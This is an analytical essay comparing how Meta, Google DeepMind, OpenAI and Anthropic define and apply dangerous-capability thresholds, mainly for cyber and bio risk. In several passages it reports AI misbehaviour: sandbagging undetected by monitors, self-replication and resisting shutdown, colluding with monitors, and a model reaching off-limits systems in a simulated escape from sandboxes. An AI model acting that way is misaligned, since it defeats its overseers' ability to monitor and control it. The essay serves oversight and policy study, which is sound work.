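| Threshold | 2025: condition and measure | 2026: condition and measure |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | Would uniquely enable a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: stop development | Continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk: develop with mitigations |
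| High | Gives significant uplift toward a scenario but does not enable it: do not release | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario: deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate (2026: moderate or lower) | Gives no significant uplift: release | Could not substantially contribute: deploy |

The gang's model could have reached "high" under either version, because "significant uplift" in 2025 was already close to a substantial contribution. The critical level changed more, because a model can now reach it without being indispensable if the danger arises during development.

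The old standard also allowed risk creep, because a model could hardly be indispensable to an attack once competitors had released similar ones. In version 2, Meta compares the cost and speed of a cyberattack with what would be feasible without frontier AI, so competitors' frontier models are no longer part of the baseline. But the change is incomplete, because Meta's glossary still defines an uplift study as an experiment whose control group can use existing AI models. Such a study would show little uplift from a model that matched its rivals, even if all of them were dangerous.

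The thresholds became easier to reach and the measures became less drastic, though the measures changed less than their labels imply. In 2025, "do not release" already came with an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate, so Meta could presumably have released a model with good enough safeguards. "Stop development" could also be temporary. Meta would pause and look for other barriers between the scenario and the catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and test again, and the model could then drop to "high". Version 2 no longer includes that procedure.

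Under version 2, Meta can continue developing a critical model once it has safeguards that reduce the risk to "moderate or lower". Meta notes that the tight security such a model needs is incompatible with active development, because too many people have to work with the model. Reaching "critical" would therefore probably still pause development, but only until the safeguards are ready.

Lowering the threshold was a real improvement, because a strict measure gives little protection if almost no model triggers it. But the change makes protection depend much more on the safeguards. Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 even though it could not rule out "high" in two domains, because it judged the model's safeguards sufficient. The framework's example of an acceptable standard is fairly low. For one set of dangerous biology questions, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time, and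 at least 40% of the time when users try typical tricks to get around its refusals. Muse Spark 1.1 did far better, refusing 97.7% of the time without such tricks and 96.8% with them, but a model that refused much less often could also have met the example standard.

### Telling "high" from "critical"

In the 2025 version, "high" and "critical" risk were hard to tell apart. A high-risk model gave significant uplift toward a scenario, and a critical one uniquely enabled it. But a model that gives attackers enough help to succeed arguably does both. To separate the two, Meta had to decide whether those attackers would have failed without the model. Meta acknowledged that uplift could not yet be measured definitively, and left the decision to experts and senior managers. Their judgment determined whether Meta would block the model's release or halt its development.

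Version 2 distinguishes the levels mainly by when the danger arises. A model is "high" if releasing it could contribute substantially to a scenario, and "critical" if developing it further could do so. Danger during development might come from someone stealing the weights, from Meta's internal use of the model, or from the model acting on its own.

This is clearer in principle, but the levels still overlap. A stolen high-risk model could do much the same damage as a released one, so unless Meta thinks theft is very unlikely, many high-risk models could also qualify as critical. For cyber, Meta gives examples of test results that would make a model "high" but none that would make it "critical", so even with all the scores, a reader could not use the framework to tell which of the two levels applied.

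### Are outcomes more stable than capabilities?

Meta's argument for its format depends on outcomes remaining stable for longer than capabilities do. The evidence from the 14 months between the two versions of its framework is mixed, since Meta rewrote all three cyber outcomes but changed the three chemical and biological ones very little.

The reason seems to be that the original Cyber 1 described a capability rather than an outcome. "Automated end-to-end compromise" is something an AI can do, and the harm comes later, when a factory shuts down or a company loses its secrets. The original Cyber 2 had the same problem, since it described finding and exploiting flaws before defenders could fix them. Meta added the resulting harm to both entries when it revised them. The original Cyber 3 already named a harm, widespread economic damage from scams, and its wording changed less. This partly supports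 Meta's claim, because the parts that described capabilities needed the most revision.

The capabilities themselves went out of date even faster. In 2025, Meta's example capability for Cyber 1 was solving "complex" capture-the-flag challenges at a professional level. In 2026, it listed Cybench, a set of professional-level challenges, as a source of "simple" ones. By July, Muse Spark 1.1 was solving nearly all the Cybench challenges, yet it completed an attack scenario only once in 200 attempts. If Meta had made capture-the-flag skill its threshold, it would have declared the model dangerous even though that skill did not yet translate into carrying out whole attacks.

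But Meta still has to test capabilities to decide what to do with each model, because it cannot wait to see whether the outcome occurs. In the July report, Meta describes the high threshold as "defined in terms of model capabilities". The 75% score and the practice networks will go out of date, as the older challenges did. But the outcome stays the same, so when models master the current test, Meta can choose the next one by asking what still keeps them from a damaging attack.

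Some of the stability comes from vagueness. An outcome defined as "significant financial loss" can still apply after almost any change in technology because it includes no figure. In 2025, Meta wrote that its approach would produce "precise and somewhat durable" thresholds. In 2026, it said it aimed for a framework that is "durable and appropriately scoped", and no longer mentioned precision.

Meta departs from this format for loss of control. It considers many of the possible harms unforeseeable, so it lists failures of oversight instead of harms.

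## Google DeepMind's format: critical capability levels

Google DeepMind also reasons backward from harm to capability, but its Frontier Safety Framework includes little of that reasoning. The framework consists mainly of critical capability levels, the company's name for its capability thresholds. It gives one sentence and a short note on security for each level, whereas Meta provides an outcome, a scenario and example capabilities.

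### From paths to a minimal set

Google DeepMind identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then defines each critical capability level as the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm through them.

Suppose analysts conclude that a criminal gang needs three things to shut down a regional power grid: a way into the network, knowledge of the equipment that controls the power, and a way to stay hidden throughout the attack. The gang can already break in and can pay someone to hide its tracks, but it knows nobody who understands the equipment. The minimal set of capabilities for this path therefore contains only the ability to explain the equipment. If the analysts had assumed a gang too poor to hire anyone, the model would also have to help it hide, and the threshold would be harder to reach.

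Google DeepMind says it has developed "specific scenarios" for each of its risk domains, but the framework does not include them, so readers cannot tell what kind of malicious group a threshold assumes. Several thresholds refer to these scenarios, including the weapons level, which mentions "reference scenarios", and the manipulation level, which mentions "identified high stakes contexts". The glossary in version 3.1 explains neither phrase. The company also builds its tests around the scenarios, so outsiders cannot check whether the tests cover the right paths to harm.

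### The cyber level in four versions

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had two cyber levels, one for attacks on poorly defended organizations and one for major attacks (Google DeepMind, 2024). Google DeepMind (2025) rewrote both in version 2.0, and version 3.0, released seven months later, had only one cyber level.

| Version | Attacks on poorly defended organizations | Major attacks |
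|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | The model can fully automate opportunistic attacks | The model enables an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure |
| 2.0, February 2025 | The model drastically cuts the cost of complete attacks, for example by automating them | The model gives significant help that cuts the overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more |
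| 3.0, September 2025 | No separate level | The model gives enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" |
| 3.1, April 2026 | No separate level | Same wording as 3.0 |

Version 1.0 described tasks and, for major attacks, specified who would carry them out. That wording did not cover a model that helped only professionals, however much damage they did with it. Version 2.0 covered such models by measuring cost instead, and it gave a number. Version 3.0 removed the number and specified neither an attacker nor a task.

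Expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance that each succeeds and by the damage a success would do. Additional expected harm is the difference from a baseline without generative AI. The hypothetical figures below assume each successful attack does $5 billion in damage.

| | Cost of an attack | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Expected harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
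| Without generative AI | $1 million | 10 | 2% | $1 billion |
| With model A | $100,000 | 20 | 1% | $1 billion |
| With model B | $300,000 | 40 | 2% | $4 billion |

Model A makes attacks ten times cheaper, which meets version 2.0's threshold for major attacks. But defenders use the model too, so each attack is half as likely to succeed and the expected harm does not change. Model B reduces the cost of attacks less than tenfold, yet it attracts so many more attackers that expected harm rises by $3 billion a year. Under the newer wording, B is rightly considered the more dangerous model. The framework does not define "severe", however, so it is unclear whether $3 billion a year is enough for B to reach the level.

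Because the baseline excludes all generative AI, competitors' releases cannot cause risk creep in the threshold itself. They can still cause it later, when Google DeepMind decides which safeguards a model needs. If similarly capable models are publicly available with few protections, the company may conclude that releasing its own adds little risk.

### Clues in the security column

Google DeepMind recommends a level of security for the weights of any model that reaches a critical capability level, and briefly explains why. The explanation is about theft, but to argue for a given level of security, the company has to consider who might steal the model and how much damage would follow. The explanation therefore includes parts of the threat model that the threshold omits.

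The cyber row of version 3.1 contains three judgments:

- Well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks.
- If someone did steal it, automated cyber-defense and social adaptation could limit the damage.
- Stronger security would slow innovation, and the company thinks that cost is probably not warranted.

The reasoning in the weapons row is different. Some defenses are hard to build, but the attackers who would gain most are unlikely to be able to steal the model.

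The argument about adaptation is plausible for a software company that can repair a flaw within days. It is weaker for a hospital or a water utility, because a thief could start using the model immediately and these organizations may run old equipment for years. The row does not distinguish between these targets.

In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described major cyberattacks as the work of fairly well-resourced attackers who might target critical businesses, national governments and infrastructure. It expected the model to lower these attackers' costs, which could make such attacks much more frequent. For the other cyber level, it explained that people with limited expertise could already attack poorly defended organizations, and that the danger was that they could do so cheaply and at scale. Google DeepMind removed these details from the column when it shortened the thresholds in version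 3.0.

In version 1.0, the text beside each threshold explained why the ability was dangerous. Google DeepMind wrote that severe attacks on important targets took significant expertise and effort at every stage, and that a model could help amateurs with the difficult steps. That version did not yet assign a security level to each threshold.

In April 2026 Google DeepMind raised its security recommendation for cyber from level 2 on the research institute RAND's scale to a new "Security Level 2+". The addition is meant to protect against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states, with measures such as dedicated insider-risk teams and background checks. The cyber row still justifies the recommendation with the same two sentences that Google DeepMind used in September 2025 to argue that nothing above level 2 was likely to be warranted. Those sentences mention only states as potential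 thieves, and the reason for the increase appears only in the framework's list of changes.

### Alert thresholds and tracked capability levels

A model could pass a critical level between tests, so Google DeepMind sets an alert threshold slightly below each level. In 2024 it aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts gains from better algorithms, and after every three months of fine-tuning. Under version 3.1 it assesses each new frontier model before the first external release, with an exception for some low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. It also assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the case that the risk is acceptable.

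When a model crosses an alert threshold, the company examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves safeguards. If the risk is acceptable and the critical level still looks distant, the company may instead move the alert threshold.

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels, for harm that is "significant but not severe". Flynn and colleagues explain that these levels help the company spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner.

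In the example of the town with the lock-picking tutor, the threshold was 27 successful beginners in 100. An alert threshold might be 22, because reaching it would suggest that the next tutor could reach 27. A tracked level would be based on a smaller harm than the council's 500 extra break-ins a year, such as 100. That takes ten more burglars, for a total of 14 out of 200, so the tracked level would be 7 in 100.

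When a model reaches a tracked level, Google DeepMind requires an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. The assessment is proportionate to the harm, which is smaller than at a critical level. For a model that reaches a critical level, the company also requires a safety case, a structured argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level.

Google DeepMind has set only two tracked levels so far, one for weapons and one for a model's stealth and situational awareness. Cyber has none, although it seems a natural candidate. Version 3.0 dropped the level for attacks on poorly defended organizations, so a model that helped criminals shut down one hospital after another might not reach any threshold until the total harm became severe. Google DeepMind says it may add tracked levels for other risks as its threat modeling develops.

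### How the company applied the cyber level

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published with the model that November, provides some of the missing reasoning about cyber risk. The company's analysts studied at least ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and self-spreading worms. They divided each attack into seven phases, from scouting the target to achieving the final goal. For each attack, one or two specialists estimated what each phase cost, and the company estimated how much of that phase AI could foreseeably automate.

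This method shows how demanding version 2.0's tenfold reduction was. If an attack costs $1 million and $150,000 of that goes on a phase AI cannot help with, making everything else free would reduce the total less than sevenfold, to $150,000.

To measure the model's contribution, Google DeepMind used challenges that test the skills behind such attacks. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest, up from six for the Gemini 2.5 models, and crossed the alert threshold, as Gemini 2.5 Pro had. The company then tried 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro solved none, and the company concluded that the model had not reached the critical level but kept its cyber safeguards in place as a precaution. The next model had the same two results, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks changes to companies' policies.

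Google DeepMind ran these tests to estimate how much the model would reduce attackers' costs on average. So it was still measuring the quantity in version 2.0's threshold two months after removing that quantity from the text. The report does not give the cost reduction that would count as severe additional harm. The decision was easy because the model solved none of the 13 challenges, but readers could not have predicted the outcome if it had solved five.

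### The argument over a harm-based threshold

Google DeepMind justifies the change by saying that it now assesses the harm a model may add in the real world, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". Flynn and colleagues say the new definitions were sharpened to identify the critical threats that need the most rigorous governance. The old definitions were weak on this point. The company acknowledged in version 2.0 that it had chosen conservative levels and that it was unclear to what extent reaching one would translate into actual harm. A threshold based on harm should also stay relevant for longer, as Meta argues about its own outcomes.

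But such a threshold is very hard to check from outside. The derivation is supposed to end with a minimal set of capabilities, yet the current cyber level specifies none. A model reaches the level if it gives enough help to cause severe harm, but the threshold was meant to show whether a model does that. Version 2.0 was also imprecise, but an independent laboratory with its own cost estimates could at least have investigated whether attacks had become ten times cheaper.

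The wording matters in practice because, under the framework, Google DeepMind deems a model's risk acceptable for further development and release if the model reaches none of the levels. For example, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think crossed the alert threshold for weapons, and for a time the company could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model, did not cross the alert threshold under version 3.0, which Google DeepMind called "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". That may well be correct, since better threat modeling can show that an old threshold was too low. But an outsider would see the same result if the company had simply relaxed the standard, and the published definition does not help to distinguish the two explanations.

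*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a GovAI member, calls the update an improvement overall and the tracked levels good practice. Its main complaint is that the framework still relies on the company's own judgment, with little outside accountability. The framework allows for outside experts "as needed" but does not specify when the company would consult them, what information they would receive, or who can block a release. The analysis suggests that Google DeepMind justify its chosen levels more fully and publish something like Anthropic's Risk Reports.

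Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. To leave a margin of safety, if it cannot rule out from the evidence and threat models that a model has reached a critical level, it applies safeguards as though the model had. This is a sensible rule for borderline results, but the company alone decides which results are borderline.

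A threshold can be based on harm and still be testable. The town council could publish its limit on break-ins, the success rate it derived from that limit, and the assumptions that connect the two. Google DeepMind could likewise state how large a reduction in attackers' costs it would currently treat as reaching the cyber level, and revise that figure when its estimates change.

Google DeepMind has instead put the detail in reports on individual models. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on cyber threat models just before its assessment of the critical level. These reports make the company's decisions easier to examine, but they cannot fully replace a precise threshold in the framework, because an if-then commitment is supposed to fix the condition before anyone knows the test results, and a model report explains the condition alongside them.

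## OpenAI's format: risk categories with graded capability thresholds

OpenAI sorts the dangers it tracks into a few categories and sets graded capability thresholds within each. Next to every threshold, its Preparedness Framework describes in a sentence or two the harm that could follow, so readers can compare the threshold with the harm it is supposed to prevent. Readers of Google DeepMind's framework have to look for such reasoning in notes about security.

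### From four grades to two

The beta version of December 2023 had four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical in every category, once before safeguards and once after. It would release a model only if all its grades after safeguards were medium or lower, and would continue developing it only if they were high or lower.

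In version 2, OpenAI called part of this method flawed. It had determined the grade after safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. A model trained to refuse questions about weapons will do badly on a weapons test, but a user who gets around the refusals can still access what it knows about weapons. OpenAI now tests a version of the model that almost never refuses and assesses the safeguards separately.

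Version 2, published in April 2025, also dropped the low and medium grades, which had played no practical part in the work. It has three Tracked Categories, each with two thresholds:

- **High:** the model significantly increases existing ways of causing severe harm.
- **Critical:** the model creates a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new way of causing severe harm, "with no ready precedent".

The two levels therefore differ in the kind of threat they cover as well as its degree. By these definitions, a model that helps thousands more criminals carry out familiar ransomware attacks is High, while one that invents a form of attack nobody has prepared for could be Critical even if only one person uses it.

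OpenAI split the old model autonomy category into three. It tracks one of these, self-improvement, and moved the other two to its research list, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. It removed persuasion from the framework entirely.

### The harm beside each threshold

| Category | Harm at High | Harm at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Terrorist attacks using known threats become much more likely and frequent | A new threat as severe as the most dangerous known agents could kill millions, with few defenses available |
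| Cybersecurity | Existing attacks become automated and more numerous, which may upset the balance between attackers and defenders | Someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself |
| AI self-improvement | AI progress may be starting to accelerate, so OpenAI must already have prepared for the next level | New capabilities and risks could emerge too fast for OpenAI's oversight to keep up |

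The High entry for biological and chemical weapons comes closest to a complete threat model. It includes an actor (a novice with basic technical training), a baseline (the tools available in 2021), the model's contribution and an outcome. The High entry for cybersecurity has neither an actor nor a baseline. Of the six entries, only the Critical one for biological and chemical weapons indicates how many people might die.

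For the other entries, readers have to assume that the harm reaches OpenAI's general floor of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. That is hard to check for an increase in ordinary cyberattacks. If such attacks cost the world $500 billion a year, the total would have to rise by 40% to add $200 billion. OpenAI does not give such an estimate or say whether the harm should be counted over a year.

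### High and Critical in cybersecurity

The cyber definitions refer to exploits, which are working methods of attacking through a security flaw, and zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Develops working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help, or devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from a general goal |
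| Response | Strong security; safeguards against misuse before release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

The second part of the harm OpenAI attaches to High is indirect. A model that can also act alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes (isolated computing environments) and monitoring that constrain it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and limit every other risk. This describes much of what went wrong in the Hugging Face incident more than a year later. OpenAI had identified the danger but still concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and major training runs. It acknowledged in August 2026 that it had not applied that monitoring to every run in which a model used tools.

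At Critical, the harm and the threshold don't quite match. The harm statement describes a model that can exploit "all software", but a model can meet the threshold by exploiting only "many" hardened systems. A model could therefore reach Critical well before it could cause the stated catastrophe. This margin of safety may be deliberate, but the published text doesn't describe what damage a model could do if it only just met the threshold.

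#### How vague is High?

The main criticism of the High threshold is that it relies too heavily on undefined words. Suppose a model can take over the network of a small company with up-to-date software and ordinary antivirus protection, but fails against a bank. One assessor could consider the company "reasonably hardened" and rate the model High, while another could disagree. The word "including" adds to the uncertainty, because a model might remove bottlenecks in a way OpenAI has not listed.

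It is also unclear whether the safeguards against misalignment apply to every High model or only to those that can act alone for long periods. The response column requires them for large-scale internal use of any High model, but the harm that seems to justify them arises only if the model also has that autonomy.

OpenAI's method partly answers the criticism because it relies on tests and review rather than applying the definition directly to a model. Each automated test has an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the level. OpenAI can follow up with expert testing, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, then makes a recommendation based on all the evidence. The chief executive or a delegate makes the decision, which a board committee can review and the board can reverse.

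Outsiders can see these scores for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) sets the indicative threshold for one laboratory troubleshooting test at 54%, the 80th percentile among 19 scientists with PhDs. The model scored 45% even when OpenAI counted its refusals as correct. The card's cyber section reports many results but no indicative thresholds, so outsiders can't tell what score would have changed OpenAI's assessment.

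### Research Categories

Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has five Research Categories, one of which covers a model's ability to act independently for long periods. Some of the capabilities in these categories need more threat modeling before OpenAI can measure them rigorously. Others do no direct damage but could undermine the safeguards against the tracked risks.

| Research Category | What the model could do | Potential response |
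|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in tests than in real use | Use tests that overcome this, or assume a cautious upper estimate of its ability |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make this a Tracked Category |
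| Undermining safeguards | Deceive people, collude with monitoring models or sabotage protections | Require safeguards that would still work |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

The lack of High and Critical thresholds makes sense while a threat model is still under development, but the tracked risks already depend on some of the capabilities that lack them. The second harm at High in cybersecurity requires long-range autonomy, and low test scores in any category are less reassuring if a model can sandbag.

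### The same thresholds in a second document

The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 has three tiers for cyber offense. OpenAI reused most of the wording of its High and Critical thresholds for the top two.

| Tier | Description | Examples | Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with active operations that use known methods | Information on published exploits; general questions about attack methods; advice on keeping a campaign going longer | No equivalent |
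| 2 | Substantial uplift to small organizations by removing bottlenecks, with the same two routes as High | Increasing the volume of existing attacks; some technical novelty; long, stealthy campaigns or short, aggressive ones | High |
| 3 | The same two conditions as Critical | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws; directing its own campaigns; adapting to defenses | Critical |

Tier 1 covers much of what "low" and "medium" covered in the beta. It is very broad, including both a model no more useful than a search engine and one that gives material help to an attack in progress. Unlike High, Tier 2 specifies an actor, "small organizations." The phrase suggests that OpenAI is thinking about criminal groups rather than lone amateurs or major states, though the company doesn't explain the choice.

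The examples make the tiers easier to picture, but OpenAI did not state the harm beside each threshold. A reader who wants both has to read the two documents together.

OpenAI keeps the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework separate because they serve different purposes. The Frontier Governance Framework is OpenAI's official framework under California's law and the public summary of the framework it maintains under the EU Code of Practice. It applies to models that meet the legal definitions, some of which depend on the amount of computing power used in training. The Preparedness Framework describes OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and can define catastrophic risk differently.

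OpenAI's strictest cyber commitment, to halt development at Critical, appears in the Preparedness Framework but not in Tier 3 or any other tier OpenAI wrote for regulators. Under the governance framework that defines those tiers, OpenAI may continue developing or using a model at any tier if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

### The Astra decision

OpenAI gave the first public notice about Astra on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, the company had concluded it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in the model. It cited expert assessments and several days of internal tests, which showed "significant advancements" in cybersecurity and in coding tasks the model carries out independently. It did not publish scores or say which of the two Critical conditions Astra might meet.

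Much better evidence came in September from tests by OpenAI's own experts. They gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard research tools, and supervised for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack after 29 hours. The browser version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so the experts asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

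The system card compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High. Irregular, the security company that also tested Meta's models, ran the first three of these tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks on real software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| "Elite" challenges of the same kind | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Long attack scenarios, solved at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
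| Breaking software similar to parts of OpenAI's internal systems | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| Analyzing programs without their source code, within four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |

On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation. Its plain-language summary restates the first condition, about unknown flaws, so the decision probably depended mainly on that one. The evidence matches that condition closely but not completely. OpenAI's expert tests covered only one browser and one operating system, while the condition specifies "many". Irregular also reported results for phones and cloud databases, but observed no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Whether this conflicts with OpenAI's conclusion depends on what "hardened" means, which the framework doesn't define.

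The designation still seems right, because a model that can break into a current browser without expert guidance is dangerous enough to need exceptional protection. Waiting until it can break into every kind of hardened system would defeat the purpose of a threshold.

#### What OpenAI did about it

OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all uses in which the model could take actions. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards. The company had already paused some frontier training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28.

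OpenAI's argument for release covered two pathways to severe cyber harm. The first was misuse by a malicious user. Astra refused 91.5% of requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for Sol, and OpenAI added further layers of detection. The second was the model itself taking unauthorized action. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach off-limits systems in 56% of tests when its usual safeguards were absent, while Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

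OpenAI released Astra on September 3, 27 days after the first notice. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features.

Version 2 required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. OpenAI instead paused some work and continued the rest under tighter controls. It could defend this by arguing that it had not yet made a firm designation in August, and that the requirement ends once adequate safeguards are specified. But version 2 gives examples of adequate safeguards only for High. OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and it does not appear to have done so. It therefore had to work out what safeguards a Critical model needed when it already had one, and then judge whether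 its own were good enough.

### When a developer cannot rule out a threshold

OpenAI acted on Astra before it had shown that the model was Critical. The Frontier Governance Framework describes this practice, stating that OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as crossing a threshold because it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Google DeepMind has a similar rule, and Meta used the same reasoning for Muse Spark 1.1. Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework comes close to this practice by requiring extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

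Under such a rule, the result depends on the quality of the tests as well as on the model. In the lock-picking example, the council's threshold is 27 successful beginners in 100. Suppose it tries the tutor on 20 volunteers and four succeed, a rate of 20%. A tutor exactly at the threshold would produce four or fewer successes about a third of the time, so the council cannot rule out that this one has reached it. If the council instead tests 200 volunteers and 40 succeed, again 20%, it can reasonably rule that out, because a tutor at the threshold would produce 40 or fewer successes less than 2% of the time.

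Some of OpenAI's tests had become too easy, a problem that larger samples would not have solved. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, even at its lowest reasoning setting. A perfect score cannot show how far a model's ability exceeds what the test measures. The score may also overstate Astra's ability, since it solved one task by recalling a different flaw that it had probably encountered in training. OpenAI had already retired two of its tests for the High threshold because models scored too close to the maximum.

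Low scores can also mislead. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. OpenAI found this only under adversarial conditions, and under the framework, sandbagging requires a tendency to underperform as well as the ability. If a later model had that tendency, a poor result would no longer be good evidence of safety.

OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a firm conclusion about Astra's cyber abilities in 25 days, but the uncertainty can last longer. In biology, the company still treats Astra as High only as a precaution. The model exceeded the indicative threshold on three of four tests, but two of those three may be too easy to be informative, and OpenAI says further laboratory studies could change its conclusion.

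This is the safer way to handle doubt. If OpenAI is wrong, it loses some time and its users face unnecessary restrictions, whereas the opposite mistake could give attackers a dangerous model. This approach also gives the company a reason to build better tests. But a threshold becomes less useful if developers assume that every new model has crossed it. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported that the company was planning as though new models could pose a High risk two months before it released the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity. The decision that now matters is whether a model is Critical, and OpenAI has not published a cybersecurity score that would rule that out.

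### What the rewrite has changed so far

eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described the August announcement as a rewrite of the whole safety rulebook. OpenAI's own wording was milder. It said it would "evolve" the Preparedness Framework to bring its safeguards together across training and deployment, and to reflect future models and the environments they work in. The announcement had no new risk categories, capability thresholds or threat scenarios, and OpenAI does not appear to have published a version 3 since then.

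The clearest change is when protections apply. OpenAI organized *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, by stages in a model's life. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors their behavior. After release, it guards against misuse and misalignment. In September, OpenAI had also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior.

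Version 2 already included safeguards against a misaligned model and required protection during development at the Critical threshold. The newer approach applies some protections earlier and more widely. Since August, for example, OpenAI has required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and tests that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This is also a capability threshold, but OpenAI defined it by comparison with an existing model and did not tie it to a particular harm.

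## Anthropic's format: capability thresholds backed by published risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains four capability thresholds, each a paragraph or more long. Most of the threat modeling is in separate Risk Reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Anthropic adopted this arrangement in February 2026, after two earlier forms of the policy.

| | Version 1 (2023) | Version 2 (2024) | Version 3 (2026) |
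|---|---|---|---|
| How Anthropic decides whether a model is dangerous | Scores on tests chosen in advance | An argument that the model is far enough below each threshold | A judgment that it explains in a Risk Report |
| Consequence | Listed safeguards, or a pause | Listed safeguards, or a pause | Modest company plans; stronger measures are recommendations to the industry |
| Main place for threat models | Short passages and an appendix | Internal reports with published summaries | Published Risk Reports |
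| Cyberattacks | An example of misuse | Under assessment, with no threshold | Absent |

### Version 1: AI Safety Levels

Anthropic (2023) modeled its AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 was for models that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities, and Anthropic placed Claude 2, its leading model at the time, at this level. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help.

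Each level above the first came with a list of safeguards. At ASL-3, for instance, security had to make it unlikely that non-state attackers could steal the weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined but promised to write the tests for it before training any ASL-3 model, and compared the process to "building the airplane while flying it". It also committed to pause training or delay releases whenever its models' capabilities were about to exceed what its safeguards could handle.

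Version 1 also set a minimum severity, which version 3 does not. It defined catastrophe as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, the same scale as in OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework. The model had to directly cause damage that would not have happened without it. Read strictly, that condition excludes a model that only makes a feasible attack cheaper, but Anthropic's definition of ASL-3 expressly included lower costs.

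### A threshold that came before its threat model

A model met the ASL-3 threshold for replication if it succeeded at 50% overall of the tasks that Anthropic listed as necessary to gather resources and survive in the real world. The tests measured what a model could do if nobody tried to stop it, and Anthropic acknowledged that this limited the risk considerably.

In October 2024, Anthropic demoted the replication threshold to a checkpoint, defined as the ability to do a wide range of programming tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. Reaching it would lead to more tests and faster work on safeguards, but would no longer automatically trigger ASL-3 protection. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had wanted some threshold in place while it developed a better sense of the threats, but came to believe that replication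 abilities at the levels it had first chosen did not call for ASL-3 safeguards.

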